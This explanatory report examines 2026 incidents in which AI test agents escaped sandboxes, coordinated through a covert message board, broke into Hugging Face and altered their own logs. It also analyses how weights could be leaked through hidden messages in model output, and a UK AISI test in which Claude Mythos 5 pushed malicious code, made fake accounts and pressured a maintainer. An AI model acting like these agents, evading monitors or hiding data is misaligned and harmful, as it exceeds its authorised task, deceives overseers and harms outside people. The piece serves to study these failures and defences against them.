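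Replacing the mirror also erased the old messages, but the agents kept what they had learned. While the earlier board existed, OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the July activity. During training, the model was sometimes rewarded for solving tasks through improvised communication, which made it more likely to try it again.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Later on 8 July, agents created a new message board on the rebuilt mirror, writing messages in folder names instead of file contents. This shows how hard it is to close a storage channel by forbidding one way of writing to it.

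On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt even though the sandbox had failed, but the agent got the mirror to make the connection instead. EchoLeak had similarly sent data through a permitted Microsoft service.

Agents thought Hugging Face might host material related to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents extracted secrets from the environment of a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they were running commands on the server.

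OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for users, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one worker. They also used systems belonging to other organisations' customers as staging points, including a test application hosted by the cloud company Modal.

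### What Hugging Face's controls stopped

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a detailed timeline. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline covers roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, 44 percent of them on 11 July.

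According to Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an allowlist on Hugging Face's dataset server stopped one early attempt by blocking the server from fetching an internal address that agents had supplied. But the list covered only remote addresses, so it did not apply when the agents took another route to the same secret and made the server read its own local files.

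Permissions in Hugging Face's cloud account were more effective. Agents explored the account mostly with trial requests that changed nothing, and the permissions blocked every real change they attempted. The agents also had write access to source code but were unable to use it to compromise a release. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its published packages.

Inside the clusters, the controls were much weaker. A setup error had given one shared credential administrator rights over several clusters, and Hatagale notes that a single stored secret contained 136 keys. Agents could also start containers with access to the underlying machines. The agents needed only one foothold because the credentials they found there gave them access to so much else. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege addresses this danger.

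Hugging Face's monitoring detected signs of the attack but did not raise the alert's priority enough to page the on-call team. The company cut off network access on 13 July, which ended the intrusion. Some agents treated the cutoff as a routine fault. According to METR, one decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

It is hard to say how much this response contributed to the attack's decline. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Some outside process probably stopped them, but METR could not determine which one.

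The agents read an internal database and obtained five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark. According to noze, network records rule out bulk extraction from the database. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that the lack of bulk extraction in the logs does not mean that no data left the database. The security training organisation SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

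### The alarm that stopped the tests

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible.

A different attack triggered the alarm that led to the shutdown. On 19 July, agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them had found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror, and used it to make themselves administrators again. A security tool flagged unusual identity requests at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37.

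In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, escaped from a container to its host machine, and created an administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved a benchmark task in the intended way.

The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that they had already been revoked, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

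| Alarm | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, network scan | Agents using the mirror as a message board and a route to other systems | Let the test continue |
| 5 July, after the mirror crashed | Unauthorised administrator account and plugins | Rebuilt the mirror and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July, unusual identity requests | Agents with extensive access to research infrastructure | Stopped ExploitGym, then blocked it from running |

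OpenAI had enough information from the first two alarms to prevent the break-in. More sensitive detection would not necessarily have helped on 27 June, when responders already knew that agents from separate runs were communicating. They needed a rule for stopping the test when this happened.

### A thousand agents and their reasoning

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Almost all their evidence came from 7 July or later. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board.

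OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of those involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks explain much of this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to explore its surroundings. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason.

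The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without carrying out the attacks. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how they obtained each flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, whereas OpenAI's account emphasises the search for solutions. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so an agent could have scored full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

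The agents often stated their reasoning explicitly. One that discovered the board wrote, "Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents." Others recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. METR found that even agents that wanted to fool the scorer showed little interest in disguising this reasoning.

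No monitor was acting on any of it, because OpenAI had focused its monitoring on coding agents.

The tool records were less reliable than the reasoning. Agents altered some of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, so companies need to keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

METR's findings also have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and they expect it made errors they did not catch. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent another incident.

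### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, and the dates make this plausible. The new message board appeared on the afternoon of 8 July, and the first disclosure of secrets from a Hugging Face server came on the morning of 11 July. If a monitor had flagged the board within a day of its appearance, responders would still have had more than a day to act.

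But OpenAI was responsible for the incident and made this claim after studying it, when its staff had already used hindsight to improve their searches for this kind of behaviour. Neither METR nor anyone else has published an independent test of the claim. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. This matters because the test asks agents to attack software, so every successful agent will reason about vulnerabilities and exploits. The monitor has to distinguish an attack on the assigned program from an attack on the mirror.

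Monitors may also adopt the viewpoint of the agent they are monitoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it read transcripts for METR. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and a model reviewing the case suggested that this might be less worrying because other agents had approved it. OpenAI's monitors may have better instructions, but they are also language models reading persuasive text.

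Even a correct alert would have helped only if the people who received it acted on it, and on 27 June they decided to let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity might have changed that decision. The rule therefore matters at least as much as the monitor in judging whether the outcome would have been different.

Still, the agents' reasoning could have helped the responders. They learned from a network scan that something unusual was happening. Reading the chains of thought would have shown them that many agents were cooperating to cheat, and that blocking one route would probably lead the agents to look for another.

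Based on preliminary experiments on some of the transcripts, OpenAI similarly claims that auto-review, Codex's tool-call gate, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging, but flagging most actions might not have prevented the attack, because the agents could try again and share whatever worked.

Suppose a gate misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, roughly the rate that OpenAI's researchers measured for auto-review on synthetic overeager actions. If 50 agents each attempt an equivalent action, and the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

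1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

In practice, a gate's mistakes are not independent, since a gate that catches one attempt will probably catch a copy of it. The agents also needed several steps to succeed. But they took very different approaches, and one success could help every agent on the board. Hatagale makes the same objection to checks that evaluate each call separately, which work better against an attacker who has to be careful than against one who can fail thousands of times. A gate would have been far more effective if an early block had also paused the run and alerted a person.

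OpenAI reports a third counterfactual, about the agents' instructions. In preliminary tests, agents that used Codex's ordinary software and system prompt compromised systems outside their task less than 1 percent as often as agents with the lighter prompts typical of research. This suggests that a simple instruction to stay within bounds might have prevented much of the behaviour. But agents can ignore an instruction, and with tens of thousands of agents, even a rare behaviour can occur many times.

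### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI first removed the mirror from the research platform and temporarily blocked all outgoing connections from the agents' runs. It required every run to use a microVM. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model and the models derived from it.

Its longer-term plan has several parts:

- High-risk runs may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. They may use a cached copy of web content if a workflow needs it.
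- Two independent layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, and neither an agent nor a compromised service should be able to change them.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.
- Automated tests, including attacks by OpenAI's own models, regularly check whether these barriers still hold.
- New tools will let responders stop all runs of a particular test or model at once.
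- A new escalation process will specify which behaviour requires a response, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can halt the work.

Alongside its wider reasoning monitoring, OpenAI is training models to resist messages from unverified sources.

The ban on indirect access is the most important change because it addresses the route the agents took. MicroVMs would not have been enough. In July, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox, and when the network controls still blocked its direct connection, it got out through the mirror.

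The web cache needs the same scrutiny as the mirror because it is also a shared service, and in May agents used it to write to Hugging Face. A safer version would serve pages that OpenAI had saved in advance and hide each run's requests from other runs. Live fetching brings back some of the original danger, and OpenAI plans to allow it case by case for lower-risk research.

Several remedies are still in development, and OpenAI has not shown how well the finished system would resist a similar group of agents. Its plan to test the barriers continuously is sensible, because the mirror became unsafe as the agents grew more capable, even though its role had not changed.

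### Was this an AI failure or bad isolation?

OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" to the world. It argues that organisations can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, because agents can share discoveries and pursue many approaches at once.

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, disagrees in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* and sees an ordinary failure to isolate hostile code. OpenAI put a service with internet access inside the boundary and let every agent write to it. Many agents shared a login, so the service could not distinguish them. Staff dismissed a correct alarm, and the clean-up left behind material that agents could use to break in again. Designers of web browsers and other sandboxes have long assumed that their first barrier will eventually fail, so they add others to limit the damage.

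The Italian technology firm noze reaches a similar conclusion about Hugging Face. The agents exploited some unknown flaws, but the intrusion became serious because of two common mistakes: a credential had too many permissions, and keys were stored where a compromised program could read them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes the opposing view that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. The second escape supports this view, because agents found another way out within hours of the restart, even though OpenAI's responders had just closed the known flaws in the mirror. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results might help others, which would be unusual for human intruders. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, also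 reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

Horatau has the better explanation of how the agents got out. Most of the weaknesses would have been dangerous with a skilled human attacker in the sandbox, and using the message board took no special skill. The agents' behaviour also mattered. Many of them understood that they were exceeding their task, and OpenAI's later tests suggest that different instructions would have made this behaviour much rarer. Either better isolation or better-behaved agents could have prevented the break-in.

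A sandbox's designer has to plan for the agents to misbehave, especially when the test is meant to measure how well they can attack software. OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards to allow that measurement, so containing the models depended mostly on the boundary.

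## Hidden messages in permitted output and the theft of model weights

After the July break-in, OpenAI could cut its test agents off from the internet. A company that sells access to a model can't do the same, because the model's answers have to leave the data centre to reach customers. Any answer might contain a hidden message, just as Lampson's bookkeeper could hide a client's figures in the pence of an invoice. The theft of model weights is a useful case for estimating how much this matters, because the size of the weights is roughly known and the leak can be counted in bits.

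Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The weights have to be on the inference servers, the machines that answer customers' requests. An attacker, either a person or an agent, could take control of one of these servers and hide pieces of the weights in its answers, while an accomplice posing as a customer collects them.

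### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, which makes them much harder to smuggle out than a password. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4 that May, describes a control that takes advantage of this size by limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. An attacker who stays under the limit needs a long time to copy the weights, and one who exceeds it creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block.

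How long this delays a theft depends on the bandwidth limit, which Anthropic did not publish. Transferring a terabyte takes less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. It planned to lower them until even an attacker who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving and why. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The measures were not meant to stop state attackers who target Anthropic specifically, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

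The limits were still in place in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on a later report by the company. They were one of ten controls Anthropic listed for protecting weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how close it has come to its goal.

A limit also can't be lower than the traffic customers need, which is often hundreds of gigabytes a day (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). An attacker who hides the weights in ordinary answers adds nothing to that total, so a control that measures only volume can't detect the theft.

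### Why reading the answers is not enough

The next step is to inspect the answers. A simple filter can look for long strings of digits, and a better one can use a language model to flag improbable-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues consider both worthwhile as a low-overhead first defence, but an attacker can hide data in text that reads naturally.

Cryptographers have studied this situation since 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every letter between them and will punish them at any sign of a code. They have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. In the theft of weights, the compromised server and the accomplice are the prisoners, and the company's monitoring is the warden.

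Whether the warden can catch them depends on how much their letters differ from ordinary ones. Suppose an assistant begins half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", at random. An attacker could use this choice to send one bit per reply. If the attacker encrypts the data first, ones and zeros are about equally common, so the replies still split about evenly between the two words. But if the assistant normally says "Sure" 90 percent of the time, an even split makes "Certainly" five times as common as usual, and a warden who counts the words will notice.

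The standard measure of this departure is relative entropy. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a text *x* in ordinary use, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability when the texts carry hidden messages, then

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) × log₂(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

added up over all possible texts. When the assistant normally uses both words equally, *D* is zero. When it normally says "Sure" 90 percent of the time, *D* is

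0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per reply.

A warden who never makes a false accusation has at least a 2^(−*D*) chance of missing the scheme. For a single reply with *D* = 0.53, this minimum is 69 percent. Evidence from independent replies adds up, so after 20 such replies the minimum falls below 0.1 percent. When *D* is zero, an honest server would produce the same texts equally often, so this warden always misses the scheme, no matter how intelligent the warden is or how many replies it reads.

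Rinberg and colleagues cite a proof that, if ordinary cryptography works, then for any check that is practical to run, there is a way to hide messages in text so that the check flags it hardly more often than innocent text. Hiding messages this way may take an impractical amount of computation, but the proof means that no practical content filter is guaranteed to catch every hidden message.

A text can't carry more hidden bits than its entropy, which measures how much freedom the writer had in producing it. If only one reply was possible, it carries no hidden bits. A defender can therefore limit a leak by reducing that freedom, even if they can't recognise a hidden message.

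### Recomputing the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues use this to remove most of the freedom in choosing a reply's tokens. Thousands of replies may look plausible to a reader, but given the seed, usually only one token is correct at each position.

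Their check has five steps:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the internet logs every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server selects some of the logged replies at random, so that the attacker can't predict which ones it will check.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and reply together. One pass gives the probabilities at every position, which takes much less computation than writing the reply again.
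4. It uses the seed to work out which token the software should have picked at each position, and scores how plausible the actual token is.
5. The security team investigates replies that differ too much.

Even honest servers don't always reproduce the same tokens. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. About 95 percent of the partial texts in the outputs had only one continuation, and most of the rest had two.

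The check has to accept differences that rounding could explain, which leaves the attacker some freedom. If it accepts *a* different tokens at a position, the attacker can send at most log₂(*a*) bits there. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2 percent of positions were open in this way. If each allowed two tokens, a reply could carry

0.02 × log₂(2) = 0.02 bits per token,

or about ten bits in a reply of 500 tokens. They warn that this is a simplification, because an attacker might find prompts with more open positions.

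They tested the check on replies to 500 prompts, using four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker trying to avoid detection could send less than 0.5 percent of the data they could otherwise send. In their example, this lengthens a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. The calculation gives the most data an attacker could send based on what the check accepts, so a real attacker would probably send less.

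The paper is less clear about how often the check flags harmless tokens. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If errors were independent, a harmless 500-token reply would have about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one flagged token at a rate of 0.01 percent, and about a 99 percent chance at a rate of 1 percent.

The check also works only if the attacker can't control the verification server, the logs, the random selection or the seeds. The logs are a particular concern because OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records in July. The verification server also needs protection because it holds a copy of the weights. But it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so a company can limit its outgoing data far more strictly. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no other way to send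 data out, such as varying the timing of replies.

### Telling a slow leak from rounding errors

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each company to decide how many suspicious ones should raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token in the most serious category, on sequences of 250 replies. The rule raised an alarm in 98 to 100 percent of the harmless sequences, but in none of those where an attacker without the seed was hiding data. The most serious category fit rare rounding errors better than it fit the attack.

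Their alternative accumulates evidence over many replies. It first measures how often harmless replies contain a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain, and sets a cautious upper estimate *q* for that rate. It then keeps a score that starts at 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The test chooses λ, the size of the step, from earlier replies only.

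Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If the server is honest and 10 percent of replies contain a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attack raises the share of replies with a mismatch to half, the score typically passes 200 after about eleven replies. The actual test averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as a mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

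A company can keep checking the score after every reply indefinitely, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 percent. That figure includes the chance that the initial measurements were misleading. The guarantee assumes that later traffic resembles the harmless traffic used at the start, so a software update or a new kind of prompt may require new measurements.

In the experiments, the test never raised a false alarm and always caught the attacker without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies. An attacker with the seed could imitate rounding errors much better. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues always caught this attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which makes more rounding errors, they never caught the attacker within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token.

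### A terabyte and a 256-bit key

The same leak can be negligible for one secret and disastrous for another. Assume that the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and that the service produces 100 billion tokens a day. Assume also that the attacker can use all of them. At one hidden bit per token, the theft takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 80 days.

If a defence makes the leak 200 times slower, it takes 16,000 days, or about 44 years. By then the model would be worthless.

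However, the 200-fold slowdown that Rinberg and colleagues calculated probably doesn't apply to an attacker who starts at one bit per token. They appear to compare against an attacker who can send any token, which allows about 16 bits per token. A 200-fold reduction leaves 0.08 bits per token, and at that rate stealing the weights would take 1,000 days, which is still much longer than five days.

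The table compares the weights with a 256-bit encryption key, using the same assumptions:

| Hidden bits per token | Time to send the weights | Tokens needed to send the key |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (any token allowed) | 5 days | 16 |
| 1 | 80 days | 256 |
| 0.08 (0.5 percent of 16) | 2.7 years | 3,200 |
| 0.005 (200 times slower than 1) | 44 years | 51,200 |

Even in the last row, the key fits in about a hundred replies of 500 tokens, which the whole service would produce in less than a twentieth of a second. Limiting the leak rate therefore protects large secrets but not small ones.

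Stealing a small secret can also give an attacker access to the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly protected storage system and then needs to get only the decryption key out of the main servers.

An alarm may also come too late to stop the theft of a key. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the attacker without the seed could send about 0.18 bits per token through Qwen3-32B, whose replies averaged roughly 450 tokens. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes four replies, but the alarm typically came after nine. An attacker stealing a terabyte of weights would have sent less than a billionth of them by the ninth reply.

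Governments have long accepted that some leakage is impractical to prevent. The US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, classed covert channels faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It described channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

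A single limit in bits per second is a poor guide to safety unless it accounts for the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. An AI service is also much faster than the computers of 1985. In the last row of the table, the service as a whole still leaks about 5,800 bits per second, 58 times the Orange Book's threshold for a fast channel.

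### When the model hides the message

Recomputing a model's output on a trusted copy can reveal that a server has interfered with it, but not that the model itself has hidden a message in it, because the trusted copy would produce the same text. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no defence if giving away its weights is part of the model's intended behaviour. It also wouldn't catch an agent that read a password in a file and hid it in a report, since the trusted copy would hide it too when given the same file, prompt and seed.

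Recent work provides strong evidence that language models are effective tools for hiding messages. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) states its main finding in its title. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that some hidden messages remain undetected even when the defender has the model and the seed, though these messages carry only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

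In both cases, people chose the message and wrote software that used the model to hide it, so neither case shows that models hide messages on their own initiative. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and the agents on the message board in July mostly communicated openly. But if a company reads text and finds no hidden messages, that is only weak evidence that there are none, because reading wouldn't reveal the best-hidden ones.

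### Defences and their costs

A fixed format limits how much information an agent can hide in an answer. If an agent has to choose one of eight categories for a customer complaint, its choice can carry at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. The timing of the answer can carry more, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding or cutting them to standard lengths. Fixed formats are practical for forms and classifications, but too restrictive when a customer wants a program or an essay.

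Another option is to have a second model paraphrase the answer, which should damage any hidden message that depends on particular words. Censors used the same method in the twentieth century. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply, "is father dead or deceased?", revealed that the change had destroyed a coded message.

Anthropic already rewrites some of its models' output to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, shortens and paraphrases the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Anthropic found that its defences against distillation, including this one, clearly reduced what a copied model gained in coding and cybersecurity, but considered them "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get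 round them. It did not test whether paraphrasing removes hidden messages.

A paraphrase has to preserve an answer's meaning, so it can't remove a message hidden in the choice of facts. An agent can signal through its choice of web page in much the same way. A second model also can't freely reword code, figures or quotations. Using one adds cost and delay to every answer and may introduce mistakes, and it offers no protection if it runs on the compromised server.

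Limits on volume are simpler, and they work even if the message is undetectable. A company can limit total traffic, restrict how much each customer receives, and refuse to send any message that doesn't answer a request. An accomplice could open many accounts, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining these limits with identity checks. They also suggest lowering the allowance of users or machines that produce many suspicious tokens. Strict limits inconvenience legitimate customers who need a lot of output. A generous limit does little to slow the theft of a key.

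Recomputation leaves the answers unchanged, and a company doesn't have to check them all. If 1 percent of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100, which gives the company more evidence to combine. The larger expense is a separate, well-protected system that reproduces how the main one picks tokens. If the service uses a small model to draft text for a larger one, as many do, the verification system may have to reproduce that process too. Checking a sample of replies after they are sent can't stop a leak, so to block one, the company would have to hold each reply until the check finished.

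Providers can make hidden messages harder to decode by withholding the model's token probabilities from customers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them and that Google is phasing them out for its newer models. Withholding them would defeat the decoding method the researchers tested, but an attacker could use a slower one that needs only the text. It also prevents developers from using the probabilities for legitimate purposes, such as estimating how confident a model is.

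For small secrets, the most reliable defence is to keep them off the server. An inference server needs the weights to answer customers, but it doesn't need the key to last month's backup. A company can store such keys in separate hardware that decrypts data on request and never releases the key itself. Claude Code's proxy protects masked credentials in a similar way. If the server has permission to request decryption, an attacker who controls it could still have the hardware decrypt a backup. The company therefore has to restrict those requests too, for instance by requiring a second person's approval, which slows down emergency restores.

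## The UK test in which an agent put pressure on a software maintainer

A second person's approval protects a key only if that person recognises a bad request. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AISI, an agent tried to get such approval from the maintainer of a public software project, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and AISI later acknowledged that the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

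### A hard task with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a virtual machine, and none tried to break out of it.

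In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month also mostly had tasks they couldn't solve. But difficulty isn't the full explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way despite having the instructions it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

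### Fake accounts and a malicious pull request

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software the target might install. It searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and chose one unrelated to the test. It researched the maintainers, submitted a pull request containing malicious code, and created several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them, and sent messages and files to people through an online file-transfer service.

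When somebody publicly challenged the pull request, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model's reply to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment designed for suspicious files. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

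A maintainer who refuses an agent's code may face more pressure afterwards. Anthropic (2026) describes a case that happened outside any test. A maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a pull request from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind.

### Replaying the attack

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this belief mattered by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code.

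An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. In one set of replays, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program made up realistic results for its tool calls. In the other, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

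When questioned after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task instead, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section containing the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit prohibition made a large difference, while the facts behind it had no effect on their own. This is a good reason to put clear limits in an agent's instructions. But the agent still ignored the limits in 12 percent of runs, so something outside the agent is needed to block the attack.

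Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the only model in this comparison that never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

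These results suggest that an agent's correct answer about whether its next step is acceptable is weak evidence of what it will do. This matters for developers who might use such questions to decide whether to let an agent proceed. However, the researchers compared separate continuations of the task, so they did not test whether having to answer would have changed the agent's next step.

### Differences between models

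Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the attack was a one-off. Each challenge had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and analysed why models stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
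|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops mainly because of obstacles may attack when it faces fewer of them or gets better at overcoming them. The attack rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported Astra's higher rate from tests before the model's public release.

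Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The data can't show whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing when researchers are testing them.

The figures for Astra and Opus 4.8 also need caution. Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, which probably lowered its rate.

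### Ordinary web traffic

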